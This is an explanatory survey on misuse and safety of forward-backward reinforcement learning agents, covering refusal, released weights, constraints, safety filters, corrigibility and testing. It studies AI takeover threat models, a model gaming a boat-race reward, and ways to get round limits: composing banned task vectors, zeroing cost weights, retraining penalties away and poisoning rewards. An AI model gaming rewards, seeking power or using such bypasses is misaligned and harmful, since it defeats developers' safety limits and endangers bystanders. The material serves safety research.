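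Their boat-race test is less convincing as evidence of gaming. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth onto one rewarded tile instead of completing laps, and continued even after its reasoning described this back-and-forth movement. But this was a poor strategy even for earning the visible reward. GPT-5-mini earned only 9.4, while another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps and earned 24.1. Telling a third model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0, but didn't make up for its lack of ability, since Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.4 without being told.

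### What a harmful objective costs

Someone who wants to misuse ordinary reinforcement learning has to train a separate agent for each harmful task. With an FB agent, each further task takes one calculation. The table compares the computing time, assuming that a specialist takes 10 GPU-hours to train, a number made up for illustration, and that an FB agent takes 100, which is close to what Do and colleagues reported for a humanoid robot.

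| Number of harmful objectives | Training a specialist for each | Training an FB agent | Downloading an FB agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | almost 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | almost 0 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | almost 0 |

Training an FB agent is a bad choice for a single objective, because it saves effort only after ten objectives. But a user who has access to an agent that others have trained can give it even a first objective with almost no effort. At Meta Motivo's speed, the user could try 100 versions of an objective in about 20 minutes.

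Besides needing computing time, malicious users have to specify what they want, just as honest users do, and their reward functions can go wrong in the same ways. Better methods for translating language into objectives would help both groups.

Some users are reckless rather than mistaken or malicious. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish proxy agents, which copy their users' attitudes to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose attitudes to risk developers set or tightly limit. An FB agent is always risk-neutral about its rewards, but the user decides how heavily those rewards penalize harm to other people. A user in a hurry could knowingly set the penalty too low to make the agent take a safer detour, putting others at risk.

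### No step at which the agent can refuse

Developers train language models to decline some requests. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes the common aim of making models helpful, honest and harmless, where harmlessness includes withholding dangerous output even from a user who wants it. Users keep finding prompts that get around this protection, and anyone who can train the model further can remove it cheaply. Even so, models trained this way still refuse some harmful requests from ordinary users.

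An FB agent has no comparable protection. No step between the request and the agent's action checks the request against a standard of acceptable behavior, and every task vector selects some policy. The agent may carry out a harmful request badly because it lacks the ability to do better, but a user can often overcome this by trying again.

Training the agent to refuse would be difficult because harmful requests look the same as harmless ones. A reward of 1 for s2 is reasonable if s2 is a charging station and dangerous if people get hurt there, but the agent receives the same numbers in both cases. A language model can often recognize a harmful request because it has learned about people and the world from text, but current FB agents have no such knowledge.

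Any check on the request therefore has to come from somewhere else. A language model that translates the user's words into rewards could decline to translate some of them, but a user who can enter rewards or task vectors directly would bypass this check. A harmful objective can also come from third parties who corrupt the rewards an agent receives at the time of use. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) studied this problem in a different kind of agent and reduced it through additional training.

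### Released weights and the alternatives open to an attacker

A company that runs an agent on its own computers can screen requests, keep records and block users. It loses these options if it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider publishing the weights the form of release most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse. A malicious user of a language model first has to get around its refusals or train them away, but an FB agent has no refusals, so a user can immediately give it any objective it can represent.

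Meta (2024) offered Meta Motivo's code and trained model for download in a post announcing nine research projects. It named more lifelike computer-controlled characters and easier character animation as future uses. In the same post, Meta presented a watermarking tool for AI-generated video and stressed the need for safeguards against misuse of such video, but it mentioned no misuse risk for Meta Motivo. This is understandable, since an attacker could use the model only to animate a simulated body.

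Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that open models also help independent researchers study safety and can prevent a few organizations from gaining too much power. Tu and colleagues, for example, tested their improved task inference in the humanoid environment that Meta released with the model. Whether publishing a model does more good than harm therefore depends on what that model can do.

Releasing FB agents currently seems to add little to the harm an attacker could already do, because the agents can't recognize a person or carry out a long plan by themselves. An attacker who wants a robot to do something harmful could instead control one remotely or write a conventional program. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers, reports that researchers have also made robots controlled by language models behave harmfully, so refusal training hasn't ruled out that method.

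This assessment could change quickly. Do and colleagues' method makes it easy to use one agent's task vectors on other humanoids, so a model released for one robot could soon work on others. If developers also add people and everyday objects to the state, users will be able to write reward functions that involve them, including harmful ones.

### Can better alignment make misuse easier?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that progress in alignment may increase the risk of misuse. They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems that surpass people in virtually every kind of thinking, and call such a system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned AGI might take control from humanity, because power is useful for a wide range of goals. But an aligned AGI would give the people who control it the means to dominate everyone else. Those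 people need the system to be at least somewhat aligned, since nobody can carry out a plan with a system that doesn't follow instructions. A technique that makes systems follow instructions better may therefore reduce the risk of an AGI takeover but increase the risk of misuse.

The first and last parts of the argument are open to challenge, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung address both. Critics of the first part doubt that a misaligned AGI would try to take over. They argue that extreme power may serve its goals no better than moderate power, or that the AGI may act on a collection of learned habits rather than a single goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that seizing power would have little downside for a vastly superior system, and that habits selected for their usefulness could include seeking power. They concede that some misaligned systems may be less dangerous than others,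 especially those that don't plan or whose goals are limited in time and scope.

The second part assumes that alignment means obedience to a particular group. Friederich had earlier treated this as true by definition, taking a completely aligned AGI to be one that does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree because developers could align a system with the interests of everyone who matters morally, which would leave nobody outside the group to harm. On their view, whether alignment increases misuse depends on how alignment techniques work in practice.

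The outcome depends partly on whether the system's goals keep up with changes in what its controllers want, and on who has access to the system. In static alignment, the goals match what the controllers want at one moment but may diverge later. In dynamic alignment, they continue to match, which allows longer and more sophisticated misuse. Anyone who can use a language model can try to get around its refusals, but changing its goals through training requires deeper access. Its developers have that access, and publishing the weights gives it to everyone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current techniques are general tools for controlling behavior, which people can also use to replace good goals with bad ones. They quote the developers of constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on feedback from another model, acknowledging that the method also makes it easier to train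 harmful systems.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that a sufficiently capable AGI could resist misuse if its developers gave it that goal, but they doubt that developers will do so reliably, because customers want assistants that do as they are told. Some safety research also works against such resistance, because a corrigible system, which lets people correct its goals, also lets them give it new goals for bad purposes.

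FB agents fit this argument unusually well, except in ability. Their alignment is about as dynamic as possible, since a new task vector redirects the agent at its next step. It is also as narrow as possible, because the agent serves whoever supplied the current vector, and other people's interests count only if that user or the developers included them. Changing the objective requires no special access, because it is the normal way to use the agent. Tu and colleagues' method is a small example of the tradeoff, since it makes agents follow reward functions more accurately whether the user's purpose is good or bad.

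But the catastrophic part of the argument doesn't apply to present FB agents. It depends on a system powerful enough to dominate humanity, and a robot that carries boxes is nowhere near that powerful. For these agents, the argument supports only the conclusion that greater obedience and ability will make misuse more harmful unless something else limits it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look for measures that reduce one danger without increasing the other. Among technical approaches, they favor research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behavior stable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs. This could protect a language model's refusals from manipulative prompts. It would help less with an FB agent, because a harmful reward function is an ordinary input and a perfectly robust agent would still obey it. Their social proposals, which include outside risk assessments before release,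 clear liability for harm and checks on who is using a system, apply better to FB agents. They describe their conclusions as speculative, base them on only a few techniques and don't recommend giving up on alignment.

They also propose that technical papers on alignment briefly assess whether the method could help malicious or irresponsible people. In 2021, Touati and Ollivier judged that their method would have the same impact as reinforcement learning in general, which was reasonable for agents in mazes and video games. An assessment of a trained humanoid would also have to consider how little computation each new objective takes, who can supply one and whether anything can stop a harmful one.

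## Which limits hold whatever objective the agent is given?

Since a forward-backward (FB) agent can't refuse a harmful objective, any protection has to come from a limit that the objective doesn't control. Developers can put a limit in the rule for choosing actions, in the policy's training, in software between the policy and the motors, or at the point where the agent accepts an objective. How well each limit protects depends on what it guarantees and who can remove it.

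### Penalties inside the objective

The easiest way to limit the agent is to add a penalty to the reward function, but the penalty applies only if the user includes it, and a user who intends harm will leave it out.

Even an honest user can't strictly forbid a state by penalizing it, because the agent weighs the penalty against the value of the goal. In the earlier example of a detour around a forbidden state, the agent went straight through if the penalty was below about 3.7. If the user makes the goal ten times as valuable, that threshold rises to about 37, so a penalty of 10 is no longer enough. A penalty can also be lost when the agent compresses the objective into a short task vector.

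### A budget for harm

A Markov decision process is a formal model of a world with states, actions and rewards. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the limit separate from the reward by adding a cost function, which assigns a number to whatever the developers want to limit, and a cost budget b. The agent has to maximize its expected discounted reward while keeping its expected discounted cost at or below b.

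The usual way to solve this problem is to put a price on cost, called the Lagrange multiplier and written λ. For a given λ, the agent maximizes

total reward − λ × (total cost − b)

The algorithm then looks for the λ ≥ 0 that minimizes this maximum. In an earlier example of this form, s1 was worth 1, s2 was worth 2, and the user allowed at most 3 expected discounted visits to s2. Each visit to s2 therefore has a cost of 1, and b is 3.

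| λ | Best action in s0 | Highest value of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a2 | 20 |
| 0.5 | a2 | 16.5 |
| 1 | a1 or a2 | 13 |
| 2 | a1 | 16 |

The lowest value is 13, at λ = 1. This matches the total for the best permitted policy, which takes a2 30% of the time.

The budget limits only the average number of discounted visits across runs. In three out of ten runs, an agent with this policy goes to s2 and makes 10 discounted visits, more than three times the budget. If a single visit could injure someone, the developers would need a budget of zero.

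The right λ also depends on the objective. If s2 were worth 5 instead of 2, the agent would be indifferent at λ = 4, and λ = 1 would no longer keep it away. Developers can fix the costs and the budget for all users, but they need a new λ for each objective.

*Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed how to estimate it from stored policies. Each task has one list of weights for its reward and another for its constraint, so the agent can calculate every stored policy's reward and cost on a new task. The paper's agent, SFT-CoP, takes the action for which the reward value minus λ times the cost value is highest, because ordinary generalized policy improvement doesn't ensure that the combined policy respects the constraint.

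To find λ, the algorithm repeatedly picks the stored policy that does best at the current λ, then raises λ if that policy breaks the limit and lowers it otherwise. Feng and colleagues proved that this converges to the right value for mixtures of the stored policies, provided that some mixture respects the limit. Any error in λ increases their bound on the agent's loss.

The researchers tested SFT-CoP on 128 tasks in a grid of four rooms with traps, on a simulated arm with six unsafe regions, and on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering two hazardous areas. It generally failed less often than the other transfer methods, one of which simply added the costs to the reward. In the four rooms, the agent failed more often when λ was fixed at 0 or 1 than when it was estimated. Violations almost stopped when the researchers switched off random exploration after task 64. The agent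 still had to learn each task's rewards and costs by acting, so the transfer was not zero-shot.

Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, developed a related method called SafeDSR. One network predicts the successor features, and separate weights turn them into expected reward and expected cost. After each training episode, the price changes according to the rule

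new λ = λ + 0.001 × (cost of the episode − 5)

but never falls below zero. The budget is 5, so an episode that costs 25 raises λ by 0.02, and one that costs nothing lowers it by 0.005.

The agent had to reach a goal in a world of one, two or three rooms, and each step in a marked area used one unit of its budget. The table shows how often each method reached the goal within the budget during 500,000 training steps. SafeDQN uses the same kind of penalty but has no successor features. Each figure is the average of the middle half of ten runs.

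| Rooms | SafeDSR | SafeDQN | Best of 11 other methods | SafeDSR's cost per episode at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,792 | 8,164 | 6,899 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2,138 | 98 | 9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 682 | 0 | 0 | 5.8 |

SafeDSR did best where the goal was hard to find. The comparison favors it somewhat, because Girstl and colleagues tuned their own method but used default settings for the other 11.

SafeDSR also often exceeded the cost budget. Only about 50% to 60% of the episodes that reached the goal stayed within budget, partly because the agent took at least a quarter of its actions at random. In the three-room world, its final cost exceeded the budget even in the middle half of the runs and averaged 26 across all ten.

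Girstl and colleagues then moved the costly area and retrained only the weights for reward and cost. The agent changed its paths to avoid the area's new location. It even found a route when they swapped most of the permitted and forbidden areas.

This flexibility helps developers update a limit, but it also makes the limit easy to remove. Setting the cost weights to zero would switch it off and leave the agent's other abilities intact. Anyone who can edit the agent's files could do this, but not a user who can only submit rewards.

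### Penalties trained into every policy

Developers can make a limit harder to remove by training it into the policy network. Li and colleagues did this with BFM-Zero, the FB agent for the Unitree G1 robot. Training adjusts the policy network to minimize the actor loss:

− average of [F(s, a, z) · z + 0.05 Q_D(s, a, z) + 0.02 Q_R(s, a, z)]

The average covers many recorded situations s and task vectors z, and the policy network chooses the action a. Because of the minus sign, a lower loss means a higher sum in the brackets. F · z is the value of the action for the objective, and Q_D is its value for moving like a human.

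Q_R, the penalty critic, predicts the discounted total of six penalties, with weights of 10 for reaching a joint limit, 4 for rolling the ankles, 2 for slipping feet, 1 for contact between parts of the body, 0.4 for badly angled feet and 0.1 for abrupt changes in action. The critic takes z as an input because future penalties depend on the policy the robot follows. But the penalties themselves are the same for every z, so a user can't drop them by leaving them out of the reward function.

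The penalty critic is only one term in a weighted sum. Suppose the robot can carry out a request in two equally human-like ways, with its arm held clear of its body or pressed against it, and each step of contact adds a penalty of 1. With BFM-Zero's discount of 0.98, the penalties for permanent contact add up to 50, which the weight of 0.02 reduces to 1. The values of F · z below are made up.

| Request | F · z, arm clear | F · z, arm pressed | Arm pressed, after penalty | Movement that training favors |
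|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better with contact | 20 | 20.5 | 19.5 | arm clear |
| Much better with contact | 20 | 23 | 22 | arm pressed |

The penalty determines the outcome in the first case but not in the second. A larger weight would raise the threshold, but some objective could still exceed it unless the developers also limited how much F · z can vary.

The robot also doesn't calculate this sum once deployed. It runs only the policy network, which reproduces the trade-offs it learned in training. If a user supplies a task vector unlike those in training, nothing checks whether the resulting movement still avoids the penalties.

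Li and colleagues found that removing the penalties made the real robot highly unstable, because it used large motor commands and placed its feet less precisely. In simulation, removing them hardly changed the scores and sometimes improved them. However, all six penalties concern the robot's own body and movements, so they protect people only indirectly.

A user can't remove these penalties with an ordinary request, but someone who has the weights and a simulator could retrain the policy without them. A user might also get around them with less effort by searching for a task vector. Li and colleagues included the penalties when they searched for better task vectors for a difficult pose, but a user could leave them out and keep whichever vector scored best, even if the resulting movements strained the robot.

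### A safety layer outside the policy

A safety layer between the policy and the motors changes any command that would break a limit. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, lists constraints as one safety mechanism alongside monitoring, recovery and human takeover.

Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, added a layer called ATACOM to robot policies that follow written commands. It calculates

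safe action = drift correction + error correction + T(s) × requested action

The matrix T(s) reshapes the requested action so that the robot moves along the boundary of the permitted region instead of across it. For example, an arm just above a table can still move sideways when it receives a command to move down and sideways. The drift correction compensates for motion that occurs without any command. The error correction brings the robot back if a disturbance pushes it over the boundary.

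Under certain assumptions, a robot that starts in the permitted region stays there, and disturbances have only a limited effect. The layer needs the robot's current state and a model of how actions change it, in which an action's effect is proportional to its size. Developers must also write each limit as a smooth formula, such as the distance between the arm and a box around an obstacle. The guarantee applies to the box, so the arm can still hit the obstacle if the box is in the wrong place.

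Tölle and colleagues tested the layer on a real arm that picked up fruit and balls. Without the layer, the arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. With it, every run was safe and the arm completed about as many tasks on average, though successful runs took 25 seconds instead of 23. The researchers drew the boxes around obstacles themselves to make the test reliable.

They also trained a policy to play air hockey in simulation. The policy broke the limits throughout training when the layer was absent and respected them when it was present. The layer had the same effect whatever the policy had learned so far, which is what a retargetable agent needs.

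Humanoids are a harder case, because a humanoid that stops in the middle of a step may fall. Several recent filters have reduced collisions, though not with FB agents:

- In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a simulated robot had to move its hands in circles that passed through its torso. Without the filter, one hand went more than 5 cm into the torso. With it, the hand never touched the torso, even though the filter's model of the robot was slightly wrong.
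- *A Closed-Form Geometric Retargeting Solver for Upper Body Humanoid Robot Teleoperation* (2026) describes a filter for a robot that copies a person's arm movements. During a rolling punch, it reduced self-collisions from nearly half of the poses to about 1.3%, but the robot copied the poses less exactly.
- *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) presents a learned filter that uses cameras and laser sensors to correct a walking robot's speed commands. It lowered the collision rate, and the researchers also ran it on a G1.

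*Layered Safety* (2026) shows how such filters fail. In tests where a four-legged robot had to dodge a moving ball, failures became more common as the task got harder. One filter failed because it planned only a short way ahead and its simplified model ignored the robot's limits. Adding a second filter that planned further ahead gave better results, including on a humanoid.

Some external layers don't enforce a strict limit. *Collision-Aware Humanoid Whole-Body Control under Imperfect Tracking Targets* (Gadde, Mailk and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned layer, wrapped around a humanoid's controller, that trades off following the command against avoiding collisions. This is the same kind of compromise that the penalty critic makes, even though the layer sits outside the controller.

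A filter can also leave the agent stuck. Suppose a filter in the three-state world replaces a2 with a0, so the agent can never enter s2. The user supplies rewards of 0, 1 and 5. At every step, the agent requests a2 and the filter makes it wait. It earns nothing, although going to s1 would have earned 10. Letting the agent choose its second-best action doesn't help, because that action is waiting, which it values at 45 because it wrongly expects to reach s2 on the next step. Developers could avoid this by keeping the filter on during training, so that the agent learns what a2 does when filtered.

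No task vector can switch off a strict layer, so it is the strongest of these limits against a user who controls only the objective. Someone who controls the robot's software can bypass it. The layer also blocks only what its formulas describe, so one that prevents collisions won't stop a robot from delivering something dangerous.

### Restricting who sets the task vector, and to what

Developers can also control the input by requiring users to identify themselves or by limiting them to a menu of approved objectives. If the menu is short, developers can test every objective on it, but they lose most of the benefit of a retargetable agent.

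Banning harmful task vectors would preserve more of that benefit, but a complete list is hard to draw up, because adding two reward functions adds their task vectors. In the three-state world with one dimension per state, suppose the developers ban (0, 0, 1), the vector for "reach s2". A user could combine two requests that look harmless:

"reach s1 or s2" + "avoid s1" = (0, 1, 1) + (0, −1, 0) = (0, 0, 1)

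The developers would have to check the final vector rather than its parts. Banning one exact vector isn't enough either, because (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0.1, 1) also send the agent to s2. In this world they could ban every vector whose third entry is the highest. BFM-Zero's task vectors have 256 entries, none of which has a fixed meaning, so nobody can write such a simple rule for "hits a person".

A list based on known movements would miss much of what the agent can do. Li and colleagues ran BFM-Zero with 1,000 random task vectors and compared the resulting movements with 862 clips of recorded motion. Most differed considerably from even the closest clip. They also found that a vector halfway between two others produced a meaningful movement in between, so combining two approved vectors can produce a behavior that nobody has reviewed.

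A better check would use F and B to predict, before the robot moves, how often the policy selected by a task vector will visit forbidden states, and reject the vector if the total exceeds a budget. This would apply a cost budget to the input without retraining the agent. But the predictions can be wrong. The two-dimensional agent described earlier, which is blind to s2, would predict zero visits to s2 for every task vector, so a check meant to keep it out of s2 would approve them all. Predictions from F and B also failed in Bagatella and colleagues' test with a constraint.

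Whoever runs the software can remove any of these checks, and released weights come without them. Even a check that judges each vector correctly on its own can miss a harmful plan made up of harmless steps.

### An agent that stays correctable

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose a different kind of built-in limit. Their agent's one overriding aim would be to keep certain named people, its principals, able to understand, correct and shut it down. It would carry out other tasks only because following instructions is part of being correctable. The proposal concerns large general-purpose models such as language models, and the paper presents a research plan but no experimental results.

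An FB agent is easy to redirect, but it doesn't aim to stay that way. If its training data included shutdown, the agent could have a reason to avoid being shut down under many objectives. Ollivier points out that zero-shot reinforcement learning assumes the reward is fully known at the time of use. The agent has no reason to ask what the user meant, so it may go to the state with the highest estimated reward and stay there.

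Potham and Harms's agent would treat its instructions as possibly mistaken. If told to maximize a company's profits, it would first ask about the timeframe and which methods are acceptable. It would prefer actions that people can undo and would warn its principals before doing anything irreversible.

Potham and Harms want correctability to be the agent's only basic aim rather than one value among several. When an agent has several aims, one can outweigh another, as a strong enough objective can outweigh the penalty critic. They also suggest that a mostly correctable agent might help people make it more correctable, but nobody has shown that this happens.

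Under the proposal, the agent gives up any independent ethical judgment. In one of the paper's examples, a principal orders the agent to kill a burglar. The agent warns that killing is irreversible and suggests disabling the burglar instead, but obeys when the principal insists. In another, the agent sets up a camera to photograph strangers without their consent. Potham and Harms classify it as a failure if the agent refuses to write a Holocaust-denial pamphlet, or gives usable food to a food bank after being ordered to throw it away, because it would be putting its own values ahead of its principal's control.

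Such an agent would still restrict who can give it orders. If it has several principals and some tell it to stop listening to another, it refuses unless they all agree. An FB agent, by contrast, follows whichever task vector it received last. But the restriction on orders protects only the principals, and everyone else depends on the principals' good intentions. Potham and Harms therefore call for certification of principals, audits, legal liability and technical limits that block some harmful actions whatever a principal orders. Those limits would have to come from outside the agent's single aim, since that aim gives it no reason to refuse harmful orders.

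## How can an agent be tested when its objective is not known in advance?

Developers need evidence that the limits they build in will hold for objectives nobody has supplied yet. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has one policy, so testers can run it from many starting points and learn a good deal about how it will behave in use. A zero-shot agent has a policy for every task vector. In the three-state world, testers could check all three best policies. But BFM-Zero's task vector has 256 entries, and testers who see the robot walk forward safely learn little about what it will do when a user wants it to crouch.

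### What researchers test now

Zheng and colleagues used two common benchmarks. ExORL provides recordings of simulated robots that explored without a task, and OGBench provides mazes and object-moving problems in which the agent has to reach a goal. Researchers train an agent on the recordings and average its scores on four tasks per ExORL environment or five per OGBench environment, which is a small sample of the endlessly many objectives the agent accepts.

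The humanoid tests for Meta Motivo cover many more tasks, but people chose those too. Tirinzoni and colleagues designed the 45 reward functions to bring out a range of behaviors and picked 50 stable poses by hand. They counted a pose as reached if the humanoid attained it at any point, even if it then fell over. Neither this measure nor average reward records harm done during the attempt.

Averages can also hide a failure on one of the few tasks tested. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, report separate scores for an FB agent that had to move a point to each corner of a maze. The agent averaged 662, but it scored only 165 for the bottom-right corner, compared with 819, 890 and 773 for the other three.

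The scores also depend heavily on who runs the test. Zheng and colleagues note that earlier papers reported inconsistent results on these benchmarks, so they reimplemented every method. The table compares their average FB score in each domain with that of Asadulaev and colleagues.

| Domain | FB in Zheng and colleagues | FB in Asadulaev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 809 |
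| Cheetah | 271 | 459 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 441 |
| Large maze | 25% | 68% |
| Moving a cube | 2% | 31% |

The two groups may not have used the same four tasks for each robot, but both averaged over five OGBench tasks for the maze and the cube. In every row except the quadruped's, the two groups' results differ by more than the gap Zheng and colleagues found between FB and one-step FB. A good safety record for one FB agent is therefore weak evidence about another, and testers need to examine the network that developers will release.

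Di Ventura and colleagues warn that benchmarks such as ExORL may fail to reveal the weaknesses of particular representations, and they call for benchmarks designed to do so. Their analysis also suggests testing FB on reward functions far from those it trained on, where its predictions get worse because it has to generalize across tasks. A benchmark made up of walking, running and jumping contains few such reward functions.

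### How many random tests are enough?

Suppose one objective in 10,000 leads to a dangerous policy. If a safe policy scores 100 and a dangerous one scores 0, the average score across all objectives is 99.99. If testers draw n objectives at random, the chance that none of them leads to a dangerous policy is 0.9999ⁿ.

| Random tests | Chance of meeting a dangerous policy |
|---|---|
| 45 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
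| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

This is practical in simulation. Meta Motivo takes about 12 seconds per reward function, so testing 30,000 reward functions would take 100 hours on one machine. Running the policy takes about two of those 12 seconds, and calculating the task vector takes the rest. Testers who sample task vectors directly could finish in about 17 hours.

The calculation assumes that one run is enough to reveal a dangerous policy. If such a policy causes harm in only one run out of ten, testers need about 300,000 runs. Even if one run is enough, 30,000 tests without an incident show only that probably fewer than one in 10,000 objectives produce a dangerous policy. If users supply a million objectives, up to 100 of them could still be dangerous.

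Testing on random objectives also requires choosing a distribution to draw them from. Uniformly drawn task vectors match part of the reward prior in many FB agents, but users mostly ask for recognizable things, such as reaching a place or copying a movement. A policy that is rare among random vectors could therefore be common in use, and malicious users choose their objectives deliberately rather than at random.

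### Searching for the worst objective

Testers can deliberately look for a dangerous policy. If they know which state is hazardous, they can set the task vector to B(hazard) or write a reward function that rewards harm. The agent then produces the policy itself, and the testers measure how well it performs. This shows what a malicious user could achieve at the first attempt.

Finding an innocent request that leads to harm takes more effort. Testers need a measure of harm, such as the number of collisions, and a set of requests that an honest user might make. They run a batch of these requests, keep the ones that caused the most harm, draw new requests close to them and repeat. Li and colleagues used the same kind of search to help BFM-Zero balance on one leg, but they searched for stability instead of harm.

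Random tests can find common failures without such a search. The two-dimensional agent that is blind to s2 goes to s2 whenever the rewards of s0 and s1 are both negative, which happens for a quarter of all random task vectors. Eleven random tests therefore have about a 96% chance of exposing it. But when the task vector is long, random tests almost never come close to any particular objective. With 256 entries, the chance that a random direction lies within 60 degrees of a given one is less than 1 in 10¹⁷. Many directions may produce the same behavior, so the chance of seeing a given behavior may be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

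A deliberate search works best if harm increases gradually as requests get closer to the worst one. If one request leads to disaster but similar requests are harmless, testing the similar ones doesn't help locate it, and the search does no better than chance. How reassuring it is to find no harmful requests therefore depends on how thorough the search was.

Methods built to find good policies already search among task vectors, which shows that such searches are practical. Bagatella and colleagues searched 1,024 task vectors by drawing 1,024 predicted future states for each, about a million in total, before the agent took its first step. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) presents an FB agent that chooses what to practice by looking for policies whose future visits it is most uncertain about. It learned from less data than agents that explored in other ways. Testers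 could use the same uncertainty to pick the objectives for which the agent's predictions are least trustworthy.

### Predicting visits to a hazard before the agent moves

The proposed check on task vectors uses F and B to predict how often the agent will enter a hazardous state:

predicted visits to the hazard = F(s, a, z) · B(hazard) × ρ(hazard)

Suppose the exact agent in the three-state world has the task vector for "go to s2". For the action a2, F is (0, 0, 30), B(s2) is (0, 0, 1) and ρ(s2), the state's share of the training data, is 1/3, so the prediction is 10 visits to s2, which is correct. If we remove the dimension for s2, B(s2) becomes (0, 0) and the prediction is 0. The table shows the results for all three actions when the agent follows "go to s2" afterwards.

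| First action in s0 | Actual visits to s2 | Predicted, three dimensions | Predicted, two dimensions | Predicted visits to all states, two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| a1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| a2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Testers could catch the error by checking the predicted total in the last column, which they can calculate without knowing which states are hazardous. Every policy makes 10 discounted visits in total, so a predicted total of 0 means that all 10 are missing. However, a correct total doesn't prove that the individual predictions are right, because errors can cancel out.

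The check also works for many hazards at once. If c(x) is the harm done by a visit to state x, testers can average c(x) B(x) over the training data to get one list of numbers, h. The predicted harm of any policy is then F(s, a, z) · h. This is the Q-value formula with harm in place of reward, and h does not depend on the user's objective.

How much testers can rely on the result depends on how accurate F and B are. If the errors in the predicted visits add up to at most e over all states, the prediction for one hazard is off by at most e. With a limit of 0.5 visits and an e of 0.1, testers would have to reject every task vector with a prediction above 0.4. The training loss doesn't reveal e, so testers would need to run a sample of policies and count the visits.

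All of this follows from the FB formula, but there seems to be no published test of it as a safety check. Asadulaev and colleagues came closest. Their method, ZOL, begins with the usual task vector and uses F and B to estimate how often its policy visits each recorded state. It weights the recorded rewards by these estimates to predict the policy's total reward, then adjusts the task vector to raise that prediction. Over 16 tasks, the average score rose from 593 to 627, or about 6%. (They report a gain of 10%, which is the average of the percentage gains on the individual tasks.)

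ZOL's gains suggest that the predictions contain useful information about where policies go, but don't show that the prediction for a single rare state is accurate, which a hazard check needs. Asadulaev and colleagues also had to convert their estimates into positive numbers, because F · B can predict a negative number of visits. Scores dropped slightly when they adjusted the task vector for too long, which they interpret as over-optimization. A user searching for harmful vectors that pass a hazard check could similarly exploit errors by finding policies whose harm the check underestimates.

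Hazards missing from the training data are harder to test for, because their share of the data is zero, which makes every prediction about them zero. If an agent's recordings contain no bystanders, it will pass any check that relies on these predictions to detect collisions with bystanders.

### Why the first attempt understates ability

A benchmark score measures only the policy that task inference selects, and the same network may contain better ones. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) searched for better policies in four pretrained agents, including Meta Motivo, on 64 tasks. They adjusted only the task vector and left the networks unchanged.

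Their more reliable method, LoLA, starts from the usual task vector and samples several others near it. It runs each vector's policy from the same state for 100 or 250 steps, then moves the task vector towards those whose policies earned more reward than the rest. After only 20 episodes of practice, rewards rose by about 10% on average in the simpler environments and about 40% for the humanoid. LoLA must return the environment to an earlier state, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with a real robot. However, a user could run the search in a simulator and give the resulting vector to the robot, as Li and colleagues did.

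Sikchi and colleagues also examined why the first attempt falls short. Searches that used the true reward consistently led to better policies than searches that used the agent's approximation of it, so part of the loss comes from translating the reward into features. Searching sometimes helped even with the approximate reward, which suggests that training hadn't fully optimized the policies for their own tasks.

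The gains are not guaranteed. When Asadulaev and colleagues ran LoLA on an FB agent, it improved the average score on their 16 tasks by only 4% and lowered the average success rate on OGBench from 45% to 42%. The effect again varied widely between tasks. LoLA raised the cheetah's score for walking from 544 to 801 but lowered its score for running backward from 240 to 190. The risk from a harmful objective depends on the largest gain that any available method achieves, because an attacker can try several and keep the best result.

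Blocking the task vector that a search finds wouldn't remove the ability either. Sikchi and colleagues found that two search methods reached similar scores with quite different task vectors.

Di Ventura and colleagues consider such searches a borderline case of zero-shot performance, because the work they require grows with the number of policies in the network, whereas ordinary task inference takes a single calculation. But they also point out that a search only selects among behaviors the network already contains. For a safety test, the behaviors it finds are therefore part of what the developers are releasing.

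### Objectives that the agent discovers as it goes

A user may be unable to write down a reward function and only able to react to what the agent does. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this case, OpTI-BFM. The agent sees rewards only for the states it visits. At each step, it works out which task vectors are consistent with the rewards so far and considers 128 of them. It follows the one that would earn the most reward if the unknown rewards were as favorable as the evidence allows, then updates its estimate of the task.

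On standard simulated robots, this approach identified the objective within a handful of episodes and performed at least as well as the usual method, which needs many more graded states. Rupf and colleagues compared it with an agent that knew the task vector from the start. They proved that the total reward lost over n episodes grows at most roughly in proportion to d√n, where d is the length of the task vector. Running four times as many episodes therefore doubles the bound on the total loss and halves the bound per episode. The theorem assumes perfect successor features and policies, a reward that the features can express, and an exact search for the best candidate.

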